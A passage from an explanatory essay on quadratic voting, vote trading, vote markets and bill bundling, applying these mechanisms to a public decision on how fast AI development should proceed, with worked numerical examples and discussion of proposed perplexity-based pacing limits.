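Both ballots raised the average score compared with majority voting, but the differences were not statistically significant. Some minority victories were mistakes, in which the winning side cast more votes but had assigned fewer points. With the respondents' actual choices, total points fell in 28% of the elections with a minority victory under the bonus vote and in 36% under the quadratic ballot. Mistakes were especially common in the quadratic half because majority voting was already nearly perfect there, which left few errors to correct.

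Casella and Sanchez tested whether adding one regular vote on each proposition would improve the quadratic ballot. The change reduced the share of elections with a minority victory from 30% to 19%, and the share that lowered total points from 31% to 18%. The average score barely changed. The regular votes made it harder for a small group to win narrowly on a proposition where little total value was at stake.

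The study measured value by having each respondent divide 100 points among four propositions. Like a budget of votes, these points show only how much a person cared about one proposition relative to the other three. The study therefore doesn't show whether either ballot is efficient, in the sense of picking the outcome for which people would pay the most in total. Respondents also had no financial reason to assign their points carefully. Casella and Sanchez had considered rewarding respondents for winning on propositions they rated highly, but this would have encouraged respondents to give more points to the least contentious ones.

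### Spending bills in Colorado

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used the credit version for a real decision in 2019, when they had more proposals for new spending than the state budget could cover. The Colorado Sun described the choices they faced, such as whether tackling the opioid crisis mattered more than reducing the cost of health care.

A year earlier, each representative had 15 votes to give to the 15 bills they most wanted to fund. According to RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, this produced what Chris Hansen, the chair of the House Appropriations Committee, called a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes such voting methods, helped run the new vote. Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block ‘quadratic voting’ by legislative Democrats* (2023) reported that each lawmaker received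 100 credits and used a website that listed the bills awaiting funding.

RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* reported that the caucus had discussed its priorities for weeks without reaching a clear conclusion, and that the vote produced a clear ranking. This is good evidence that busy politicians can use such a ballot and find the result helpful, but weaker evidence that the ranking was right. Two lawmakers who each spent all their credits on one bill would give it 20 votes in total, the same as 20 lawmakers who each cast one vote for another bill. Whether the two bills deserved to tie depends on how much each was worth to those lawmakers, which the vote did not measure independently.

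The vote also had no comparison group to show which bills the caucus would have funded under another method. The voters all belonged to one party, knew one another, and were advising their leaders on how to divide a budget. A public vote on whether to speed up or slow down AI would give opponents much more reason to try to manipulate the ballot.

Democrats in the Colorado legislature used quadratic voting for several years. A Denver court ruled the system illegal in January 2024, and the Democrats had replaced it by April, according to Goodland's report on the 2024–25 budget, *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*.

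### Quadratic surveys for councillors in Brisbane

A quadratic ballot can also serve as an opinion poll, while elected representatives still make the decision. Bassetti, Chen and Dias tried this in a pilot study in Brisbane, Australia (*Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*). Some residents answered questions about ten local policies on the usual scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Others had a budget of credits to spend on votes for or against the same policies.

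Councillors then received a summary of one of the two surveys. The ordinary summary showed how many people chose each answer. The quadratic version showed each resident as a bubble, with larger bubbles for stronger preferences. Bassetti and colleagues expected councillors who saw the bubbles to follow residents' preferences more closely.

Seeing the quadratic results rather than the ordinary ones made no detectable difference to how closely councillors' support for policies followed residents' support. On a scale from 0 to 1, an increase of 0.1 in residents' support for a policy went with an increase of about 0.074 among councillors who had seen the quadratic results and 0.071 among those who had seen the ordinary ones. The council had only 27 members, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Councillors may also have distrusted the survey or voted with their parties whatever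 the results.

The paper describes randomly assigning individual residents to a survey in one passage and whole suburbs in another. This makes it harder to judge how well the study separated the effect of the survey format from differences between suburbs. The pilot showed that a council can receive, in this form, information about how strongly residents feel, but there was no sign that the information changed its decisions.

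Pollsters could use the same format to learn more about opinion on AI, by asking respondents to divide credits between the speed of AI development and other issues. The results would show how highly people on each side rank the issue, but politicians would still have to decide how much attention to give a minority with strong views.

### Votes on how AI should behave

Researchers have also used quadratic voting to ask people how AI systems should behave, but not how fast AI should advance. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues recruited 114 American users of generative AI. Participants read an AI model's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. They discussed it with a chatbot and then with one another on the Inclusive.AI platform, and voted on how to improve the model. The options were to keep the model as it was, have it provide more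 specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

The platform randomly assigned 27 to 30 participants to each of four voting systems. Half the participants used quadratic voting, in which four tokens counted as two votes, and half used weighted voting, in which each token counted as one vote. Within each half, in some groups everyone had the same number of tokens. In the others, a fifth of the participants held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence that early users often have in online organisations.

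Quadratic voting reduces the effect of such inequality but doesn't eliminate that effect. Under the 20/80 split, each person in the favoured fifth has 16 times as many tokens as each person outside it. If everyone puts all their tokens on one option, the favoured fifth casts 80% of the votes under weighted voting and 50% under quadratic voting.

The table shows the average share of their tokens that participants gave to each option. (Some rows do not add up to 100%.)

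| Voting system | Keep the model | More specific facts | User feedback | Speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 split | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 split | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

Participants in all four groups ranked the options in the same order, but Sharma and colleagues write that the voting method significantly influenced outcomes. Their clearest statistical evidence is on how participants felt about the process. For example, quadratic voting and equal tokens both made people less worried about unexpected results. The averages in the table weight each participant equally, so they do not show how much the people with the most tokens affected the final count.

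An earlier experiment on the same platform gave slightly stronger evidence that the ballot affected people's choices. For *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues recruited 183 people, including people with visual impairments and people from the Global South. Participants saw an image generator's response to a request for a picture of a nurse helping a CEO, then voted on how the generator should handle stereotypes.

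Among the 102 participants in the first round, those using quadratic voting gave about 15% of their tokens to a proposal that the model use additional information about its users, while those using the other method gave it about 27%. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not once the analysis allowed the effect of the voting method to depend on how the tokens were distributed. A proposal to track and apply users' preferences received the largest average share under all four systems.

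Participants rated quadratic voting as fairer, but rated it lower on civil liberties and participatory democracy. Some doubted that developers would act on the results. The options were all adjustments to one product, and a participant could reasonably like several of them. But many people would see the other side's victory on the speed of AI as a serious loss, so these experiments provide little evidence of how they would distribute their votes or whether they would accept the outcome.

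## Logrolling and markets for votes

Legislators can act on strong preferences without a special ballot by trading support, which is called logrolling. Someone who cares a lot about AI and little about farming can vote for a colleague's farm bill in return for the colleague's vote on AI. Logrolling can also happen without an explicit promise, when someone packs several issues into one bill. As with a budget of votes, people gain influence over one issue by giving it up on another, but a trade between two people also changes decisions for everyone else.

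### The case for trading support

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the classic case for logrolling in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). When one man passionately opposes a measure and another mildly favours it, both could gain if the first gave the second something in return for his vote. They imagined a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. In a national referendum, 51% of voters might support it without caring much. In Congress it would have no chance, because its opponents would trade their votes on other bills to defeat it.

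Trading changes a result only if the minority feels more strongly than the majority, because otherwise the majority can match the minority's offers. Trading therefore seems to solve Dahl's problem without anyone having to judge how strongly others feel. But voters in a referendum can rarely trade, because each has one vote among millions, nobody knows when the next issue will come up, and a secret ballot prevents anyone from checking whether others kept their promises. Trades over AI policy would therefore happen mostly in legislatures.

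Buchanan and Tullock's main example is a township of 100 farmers who vote on road repairs and share the cost through a tax. Only four or five farmers use any one road, so if they voted on each repair separately, the other farmers would reject it. Suppose there are 20 roads with five users each, and a repair costs $100, or $1 per farmer. The users of 11 roads, 55 farmers, can form a majority by agreeing to support one another's repairs. Each pays $11 in tax, so the bargain benefits anyone who values their own repair at more than $11.

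Other farmers will make overlapping bargains, and if these cover all 20 roads, each farmer pays $20. Compared with having no repairs, everyone gains $10 if a repair is worth $30 to each user, but loses $5 if it is worth only $15, even though every bargain looked worthwhile to the people who made it. Buchanan and Tullock expected this kind of overspending because a bare majority can ignore what its bargain costs everyone else. A farmer who refused to bargain would do even worse, because they would pay for other people's roads while their own went unrepaired.

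### How trading can hurt everyone

Trading can leave everyone worse off even without a shared tax bill. The standard example is from Riker and Brams's *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973). Three voters decide on six proposals by majority vote. The table, following Casella and Macé's version, shows what each voter gains or loses if a proposal passes.

| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
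| X | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Y | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| W | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| Z | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| T | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| V | 2 | 3 | −4 |
| All six pass | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without trading, every proposal passes by two votes to one, and each voter ends up with 2. But voter 2 would give up X to stop Y, and voter 3 would give up Y to stop X. So voter 2 gives voter 3 their vote on X in exchange for voter 3's vote on Y, and both proposals fail. Each trader gives up a gain of 2 but avoids a loss of 4. Voter 1, who wanted both proposals, loses 6.

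Two similar trades follow.

| Stage | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Voters 2 and 3 trade over X and Y | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 trade over W and Z | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 trade over T and V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All six proposals have now failed, and everyone's total has fallen from 2 to 0. Each trade raised each trader's total by 2 and lowered the third voter's by 6. Each voter made two trades and was left out of one, for a net change of 2 + 2 − 6 = −2. Refusing to trade would not have protected voter 1, because the other two could still have traded over X and Y.

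In this example, majority voting was already choosing the efficient outcome, because each proposal's supporters gain 3 + 2 = 5 and its opponent loses only 4. If each opponent stood to lose 6 instead, every proposal would do more harm than good. Each voter would then start at −2, and the same three trades would bring everyone up to 0. Trading therefore helps the group if the opponent's stake is more than 5. But the traders gain whenever it is more than 2, so between 2 and 5 they have a reason to trade even though doing so harms the group.

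Suppose X is a bill to speed up or slow down AI development. Its supporters have more at stake than its opponent, but it fails because one of them cares more about another bill, Y, and trades their vote on X for a vote on Y. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional vote trading is probably good for society, but that systematic trading can leave everyone worse off.

### Where the trading stops

Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, studied committees in which groups of any size can trade votes, provided every member of the group would gain if the committee voted immediately afterwards. An allocation of votes is stable if no group can make another such trade. At least one sequence of trades always leads to a stable allocation, however many voters and proposals there are. Other sequences can cycle, but trading eventually stops if every possible trade has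 some chance of happening.

The reason is easiest to see when two people swap single votes that change the results. Each gives up a vote on an issue that matters less to them for one on an issue that matters more. The number of votes is finite, so such swaps must eventually run out.

If everyone can take part in a single trade, a stable outcome must also be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The result of the three trades above is not Pareto optimal, since all three voters would agree to undo them. But they would then have the same reasons to trade as before.

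Trading in the example can also stop at a Pareto optimal outcome. After the first trade, voters 2 and 3 can trade again, this time over W and V. Only Z and T then pass, leaving voters 2 and 3 with 5 each and voter 1 with −8. No further trade can benefit everyone involved, yet the total value is only 2, down from 6 before any trading. Pareto optimality is a much weaker standard than efficiency, and it does not protect voters who are left out of a trade.

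Trading can also overturn an outcome that most people prefer to every alternative. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, five voters would pass all three proposals without trading, which a majority prefers to any other combination. After three trades, only one passes. Even when Casella and Palfrey modelled voters who anticipate the whole series of trades, they found cases where no series led to a stable result.

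Casella and Palfrey also tested how people trade votes in practice. In the 2017 version of their experiment, *Trading Votes for Votes*, they put 85 students into committees of five, with two or three proposals to decide. The students could see how much everyone had at stake. They offered a vote on one proposal in exchange for a vote on another, and could turn down a partner after seeing what the trade would do. Trading was open for two or three minutes, with extra time after each trade.

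When trading ended, 76% of the allocations were stable with two proposals and 64% with three. On average, students gained and gave up votes where the theory predicted they would. But only 17–26% of trades gave both partners an immediate gain, and more than 40% made no immediate difference to either. Many students seemed to collect votes on the proposals they cared about most, perhaps as insurance against later trades. In the published article, Casella and Palfrey (2021) likewise report more support for the predicted end points than for the individual steps.

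The most common final outcome was the one that would have occurred without trading. Students often widened the winning side's majority by collecting extra votes for it, so a single swap could no longer change the result. This was useful because majority voting already picked the efficient outcome on every proposal in the experiment. The study therefore could not show how often trading corrects a majority's mistakes.

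### Packing issues into one bill

Bundling proposals into one bill works like a vote trade in which no one can break their promise, because the proposals pass or fail together. Suppose three legislators each have a favourite proposal that is worth 5 to them and leaves each of the others worse off by 2. If they vote on the proposals separately, each loses two to one. A single bill containing all three gives each legislator a net gain of 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, so it passes unanimously.

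Bundling can also stop bad proposals. Posner and Weyl's three public projects, described earlier, each passed separately but together left every group 100 worse off. If they had been in a single bill, everyone would have voted against it.

These benefits depend on who puts the bill together. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* analyses an agenda setter who favours the unpopular side of every issue and can use bundles to stop popular proposals from passing. The agenda setter can also add an unpopular measure to a popular package. In the first example, a provision that would leave each legislator 0.9 worse off would fail unanimously on its own. As part of the bill, it would pass unanimously, because each legislator would still gain 0.1 overall.

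*Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) studies an even more powerful method, in which the agenda setter cuts proposals into parts and recombines them. Suppose each favourite proposal is worth only 3 to its supporter and still −2 to each of the other two legislators. All three proposals would now fail, whether separately or in a single bill, but the agenda setter can pass them all by cutting each in half and pairing halves of different proposals.

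| Bill | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of proposal 1 and half of proposal 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Half of proposal 1 and half of proposal 3 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Half of proposal 2 and half of proposal 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three bills | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each bill passes by two votes to one, but everyone loses 1 overall. As in Riker and Brams's example, two people gain a little from each bill and the third loses much more. An agenda setter could divide up three subsidies in this way to speed up AI development, or three restrictions to slow it down.

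A New York Times essay (2025) compared bundles of unpopular policies to gerrymandering and called for separate bills on separate issues. Separate bills would defeat the agenda setter in the table. They would also prevent the first package, which benefited all three legislators, and leave an intense minority with only its own votes on each issue.

### The 2025 attempt to block state AI laws

Supporters of a moratorium on state AI regulation tried bundling in 2025 by putting it into President Trump's tax and budget bill. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee's version, released on June 5, tied a ten-year moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that White House technology advisers supported the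 moratorium and that it was the top priority for large companies including Microsoft and Meta.

A moratorium on state AI laws would have removed one possible restraint on AI development, though some of those laws covered particular uses, such as deepfakes, and had little effect on overall speed. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans objected because their states already had AI rules they valued and because the pause put popular internet grants at risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee reached a compromise with the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, which the Daily Caller News Foundation described as a five-year moratorium for states that wanted a share of the federal money. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium.

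The Senate approved the amendment early on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50 that day, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House approved it 218 to 214 on July 3, and Trump signed it on July 4.

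An agenda setter can safely add an unpopular provision only if the package has support to spare, and this bill would have failed if one more senator had voted against it. Any Republican who objected strongly enough to the moratorium could therefore threaten everything else in the bill. The amendment also let senators vote against the moratorium without voting against the tax cuts.

The lopsided vote is weak evidence of how many senators opposed the idea itself. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, and MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill* reported that Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Once a provision is certain to lose, its supporters have little reason to defend it on the record. The vote also did not measure how much anyone would have given up to win. People who want slower AI development could use the same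 tactic at the same risk, for example by attaching a limit on AI training to a budget bill.

### Selling votes for money

In a market for votes, people could trade votes for money, so they would not need a second issue. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) uses a small example to show why an ordinary market fails. Ann and Alex prefer option A, which is worth $12 to Ann and $10 to Alex. Bob would pay $30 for option B. A wins a majority vote, although B is efficient.

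If Bob paid Ann and Alex $13 each for their votes, all three would be better off than under A. But Bob needs only one of their votes to win, so he will never buy both at a market price. The table shows the result when everyone can trade votes freely at a single posted price.

| Price of a vote | Votes Bob wants | Votes that Ann and Alex offer |
|---|---|---|
| Below $10 | 1 | 0 |
| $10 to $12 | 1 | 2 |
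| $12 to $30 | 1 | 2 |
| Above $30 | 0 | 2 |

Supply never matches demand. At $11, Alex would sell his vote, but Ann would rather keep hers to defend A. Once Alex has sold, Bob has a majority and Ann's vote is worthless, so she will sell it at any price. Economists have found that the same problem arises in larger electorates because the value of a vote depends on who holds the others.

An organiser can sometimes arrange the deal instead. Casella and Macé describe a model in which a floor manager collects money from the minority and divides it equally among the majority, but only if every member of the majority agrees to sell. This guarantees that nobody loses, but it also lets one person block the deal. In the original example, the forty B supporters could afford to pay up to $200 to each of the sixty A supporters, who have $100 each at stake. But if one A supporter had $250 at stake, that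 person would block the deal, even though B would still be worth almost twice as much as A in total.

Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey modelled a vote market without an organiser. Voters may choose at random between buying and selling, and supply has to match demand only on average. A rationing rule settles any remaining difference. In the equilibrium they found, the voter with the most at stake tries to buy enough votes for a majority, and the voter with the second most at stake sometimes does the same. Everyone else offers to sell. Whenever trading takes place, one buyer controls the decision.

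Buyers want a majority or nothing because a smaller share of the votes is useless. With 101 voters, holding 50 votes achieves nothing if someone else holds the other 51. The market is therefore similar to an auction for control, in which only the winner's stake matters, regardless of everyone else's combined stakes.

Casella and colleagues proved that the market does worse than majority rule when the electorate is large enough and each person is equally likely to favour either side. Even the preference of the person who cares most is almost no evidence of which side has more total value at stake, so letting that person decide is about as good as tossing a coin in a very large, evenly balanced electorate.

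Casella and Turban studied vote markets in which everyone knows which side has more supporters. When both sides tend to have similarly strong preferences, the minority wins more often than it should. Its chance of winning approaches one half as the electorate grows, even if it makes up only a tenth of the voters. If the 64% and 35% in the AP-NORC poll traded votes under these conditions, slowing AI down and keeping the present pace would have nearly equal chances of winning. The same would be true if the larger group wanted faster development.

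Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2017) tested vote selling in groups of five, split into a majority of three and a minority of two. When a leader bargained for each side, the minority won less often than it should have, but the results were better than under majority rule. When individuals traded in an open market, the minority won too often and the results were worse. Casella and Macé report that both findings matched the theory.

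Vote markets can work better if the outcome changes gradually with the vote instead of flipping at 50%. Suppose a group set AI's speed somewhere between two limits, in proportion to the votes for each. Every extra vote would then have some effect, so nobody would need a majority to affect the result. Casella and Macé report that Xefteris and Ziros found all voters can expect to do at least as well with a vote market in such a system as without one, if people do not know one another's preferences and neither side has an advantage beforehand. A later experiment confirmed the gains on average, though some participants lost. If people do know one another's preferences, only the person with the most at stake on each side buys votes, and the result can again be worse than having no market.

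Quadratic voting also uses money, but people buy votes from the organisers instead of from one another. The organisers can supply as many votes as people want, so they need not find a price at which purchases match sales. Each extra vote costs more than the last, which usually stops the person with the strongest preference well short of buying control. If Ann, Alex and Bob all believed a vote had the same chance of changing the result, Bob would buy 30 votes for every 22 that Ann and Alex bought between them, and B would win.

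## Putting the speed of AI to an intensity-weighted vote

A ballot on the speed of AI could ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether to pause development, or list several policies. It could also let voters push a dial towards faster or slower development until it settles. The format matters because a voting rule can pick only from the outcomes on the ballot, however well it measures how strongly voters feel.

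### A pause, a list or a dial

Suppose five people prefer AI speeds of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is a complete pause and 5 is the present pace. Each person's loss in dollars is the square of the distance between the actual speed and their preferred speed, multiplied by a weight for how much they care. The person who prefers 1 has a weight of 3, so they lose $3 if the actual speed is 2 and $12 if it is 3.

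| Preferred speed | Weight | Loss under a pause (0) | Loss at the present pace (5) | Loss at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $3.00 | $48.00 | $6.75 |
| 2 | 1 | $4.00 | $9.00 | $0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | $4.00 | $9.00 | $0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | $16.00 | $1.00 | $2.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | $50.00 | $12.50 | $28.13 |
| Total | | $77.00 | $79.50 | $37.63 |

If the ballot offers only a pause or the present pace, the pause wins by three votes to two. It is also the efficient outcome of the two, by $2.50, so quadratic voting would pick it as well if people bought votes in proportion to their stakes. Yet both options cost the group about twice as much as a speed of 2.5, which was not on the ballot. (If 0 stood for the fastest possible development and 10 for a pause, the same figures would describe a group that mostly wants speed.)

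Whoever writes a yes-or-no question also has a lot of power over the result. An organiser who wanted a speed of 4 could offer it against a pause, since the total loss at 4 is only $53, while one who wanted a pause could offer it against the present pace. The question also needs to define "pause", because people who would accept six months without new models might oppose a halt with no end date, and might answer differently again if the pause exempted medical research.

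A yes-or-no question is easy to understand, and the theorem on two-way votes applies to it directly. A list can include compromises and different kinds of policy. A dial allows every degree of compromise, but only if voters agree on what it measures.

### What the dial would measure

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a possible unit, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes his proposal that developers commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities once the logarithm of perplexity fell to about 0.68–0.7.

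On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, a question that a ballot could put to voters.

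Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that a limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable. Perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns to do things such as write code and solve science problems. Kaplan also warned that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which makes it harder in its own ways to ensure that models behave as intended. Companies could also use the time before the next limit to find better ways to train models.

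OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score, but Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and that the difference came largely from reinforcement learning.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and the usual score is an average per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to a fixed limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, object that companies could game the measure. For example, a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that model would be bad at predicting ordinary text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a perplexity limit would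 be better than none, though worse than other ways of slowing development.

One alternative is to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work the limit would cover. They want a definition that companies cannot evade by relabelling their work, and they would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds AI up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how companies divide their computing power, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents.

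Even a perfect voting rule would work poorly if AI speed were measured in a bad unit. If people voted for 2.5 on a perplexity scale and companies made additional progress through reinforcement learning, the actual speed might be 4. If people voted for 4 on a computing scale that also restricted harmless medical work, they might get 2.5. In either case, some people would have paid for votes and received a speed they did not choose.

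### The median speed and the efficient speed

If voters do agree on a scale, the five people in the example settle on 2 under majority rule, the median of their preferred speeds. Three of them would vote for 2 over any higher speed, and four would vote for it over any lower one. The result would be the same if the person who wants 10 wanted 5 or 1,000 instead.

The efficient speed is the one with the smallest total loss. If person *i* prefers speed *t*ᵢ and has weight *w*ᵢ, the total loss at speed *s* is

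*w*₁(*s* − *t*₁)² + *w*₂(*s* − *t*₂)² + …

The derivative of this sum is zero when *w*₁(*s* − *t*₁) + *w*₂(*s* − *t*₂) + … = 0, so the efficient speed is the weighted average

*s*\* = (*w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …).

The next table shows how the weights change the answer. The weights appear in order of preferred speed, from 1 to 10.

| Weights | Efficient speed | Total loss there | Total loss at the median, 2 |
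|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.8 | $52.80 | $69.00 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 2.5 | $37.62 | $39.00 |
| 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 5.9 | $96.46 | $196.50 |

With equal weights, the efficient speed is the mean, 3.8. The median is well below it because the person who wants 10 raises the mean. With the original weights, the person who wants 1 cares most and the person who wants 10 cares least, so the efficient speed falls to about 2.5, and majority rule loses very little. If those two people swap weights, majority rule loses about twice as much as necessary.

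Calculating the efficient speed from a survey therefore requires knowing each person's preferred speed and how quickly their losses grow as the actual speed moves away from it. Answers to the AP-NORC question show only whether people want AI to advance faster or slower than it does now.

### Paying to push the dial

Quadratic payments can find the efficient speed without a survey. The method is a version of Hylland and Zeckhauser's point scheme that uses money instead of points. Each person pushes the announced speed up or down, and a push of *x* units costs *kx*² dollars, where the organisers choose *k*. The organisers then announce the new speed and repeat the process until the pushes cancel out.

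At speed *s*, pushing the dial slightly further up is worth 2*w*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ − *s*) dollars per unit to person *i*. The amount is negative for someone who wants a lower speed. Pushing slightly harder costs 2*kx*ᵢ per unit. People push until the cost matches the benefit:

*x*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ − *s*) / *k*.

Pushes are therefore proportional to marginal benefits. The dial comes to rest when the pushes add up to zero, which means that

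*w*₁(*t*₁ − *s*) + *w*₂(*t*₂ − *s*) + … = 0.

This is the condition for the smallest total loss, so the dial rests at *s*\*. The price *k* affects how hard people push but not where the dial stops. Even if the losses are not exactly quadratic, pushes still cancel at the speed with the smallest total loss, as long as each person's loss grows smoothly and ever more steeply with distance.

With the original weights and a price of $13, this is what happens once the dial has reached 2.46.

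| Preferred speed | Value of one more unit of speed, at the margin | Push | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$8.77 | −0.337 | $1.48 |
| 2 (both people together) | −$1.85 | −0.071 | $0.03 |
| 4 | +$3.08 | +0.118 | $0.18 |
| 10 | +$7.54 | +0.290 | $1.09 |
| Total | $0.00 | 0.000 | $2.78 |

The person who wants 10 cares a sixth as much per squared unit of distance as the person who wants 1, but pushes almost as hard because the dial is so far from 10.

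At this price, if people react only to the latest announced speed, each round closes half the remaining gap. Starting from the present pace of 5, the dial moves to 3.7, 3.1 and 2.8. At a price of $3, people would push so hard that the dial would overshoot by more each round and never settle. The organisers would also have to raise the price in proportion to the number of voters. With a million people of each kind and a price of $13 million, each person would pay less than a thousandth of a cent.

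In a two-way vote, people have to guess how likely one more vote is to change the result. With the dial, every push has a known effect, so differences in these guesses don't distort the outcome. But this argument assumes that people treat each round as the last. Someone who looks further ahead might push strategically in one round to influence the next. According to Lalley and Weyl, Hylland and Zeckhauser conjectured that their procedure would reach the efficient outcome when preferences are private. Lalley and Weyl's theorem has no direct implications for this conjecture, because it covers a choice between two outcomes, not a level that can take any value.

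A credit-based vote on AI's speed would have to draw on a budget shared with other issues because, as Tideman and Plassmann note, points need an opportunity cost. If people could use their credits only on AI's speed, almost everyone would use all of them to push for faster or slower progress, and the result would settle at the median preferred speed.

### When danger or benefit jumps at a threshold

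Small pushes reflect only the effects of small changes, so the dial can fail if something important happens suddenly at a certain speed. Suppose there are five million voters, a million for each preferred speed in the example, each with a weight of 1. The dial rests at 3.8, where the average loss is $10.56.

Now suppose that any speed above 3 causes an accident that costs everyone another $20. The average loss is then $30.56 at 3.8 but only $11.20 at 3. Every voter would be better off at 3, including those who want 10. But the accident costs the same at 3.7 as at 3.8, so it gives voters no extra reason to pay for a small reduction. No individual can afford to lower the speed all the way from 3.8 to 3, so it can stay at 3.8.

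A sudden benefit causes the same problem. If a treatment worth $20 to everyone arrived only at speeds of 6 or more, all five groups would prefer 6 to 3.8, but the dial could still stop at 3.8.

If people know where the threshold is, the organisers can first hold a yes-or-no vote on whether to cross it, then use a dial to choose among the speeds on the winning side. If nobody knows where it is, the dial may work better. Suppose voters think the accident is equally likely to start at any speed from 0 to 10. Each extra unit of speed then adds a tenth of $20, or $2, to each person's expected loss. People push the dial down harder, and it settles at 2.8. This works only if voters have a reasonable idea of the danger.

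### Several options at once

Many AI policies do not fit on a single scale. Voters might have to choose between licensing developers, limiting computing power, pausing only the largest models and leaving companies alone. Eguia and colleagues study a procedure designed for choosing among several options like these. People buy votes for or against each option at a quadratic price.

The option with the most net support does not win automatically. The organisers draw the winner at random, and if *V*ₖ is the net support for option *k*, its chance of winning is

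e^*V*ₖ / (e^*V*₁ + e^*V*₂ + …).

If three options have net support of 4, 2 and 0, their chances of winning are about 87%, 12% and 2%. In a small group, an unpopular option can still win. The leading option's lead widens as the group grows, and Eguia and colleagues prove that the chance of choosing the efficient outcome approaches 100%, while each person's payment shrinks towards zero. The theorem assumes that voters' preferences are drawn independently from the same distribution, known to all voters, and that no two options have the same average value.

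This result depends on letting people vote against options. Suppose half the voters want to halt AI and half want full speed, but both halves would be nearly as happy with a moderate pace. If people could only vote in favour and everyone expected a contest between the two extremes, a vote for the moderate pace would seem wasted, and one of the extremes would win. With negative votes, each half spends as much opposing the other's favourite as the other half spends supporting it. Both extremes end up with net support near zero, so even a little support puts the moderate pace ahead.

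Eguia and colleagues do not recommend the procedure as a country's main way of settling ideological questions. Their theorem ignores differences in wealth and risk aversion, so they consider it more relevant to groups such as the 300,000 firms in the US Chamber of Commerce. The procedure can also fail in small groups, when voters collude, or when their preferences are correlated. Preferences about AI may well be correlated, since an accident or medical breakthrough could shift many people's views together.

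### Different values and different beliefs

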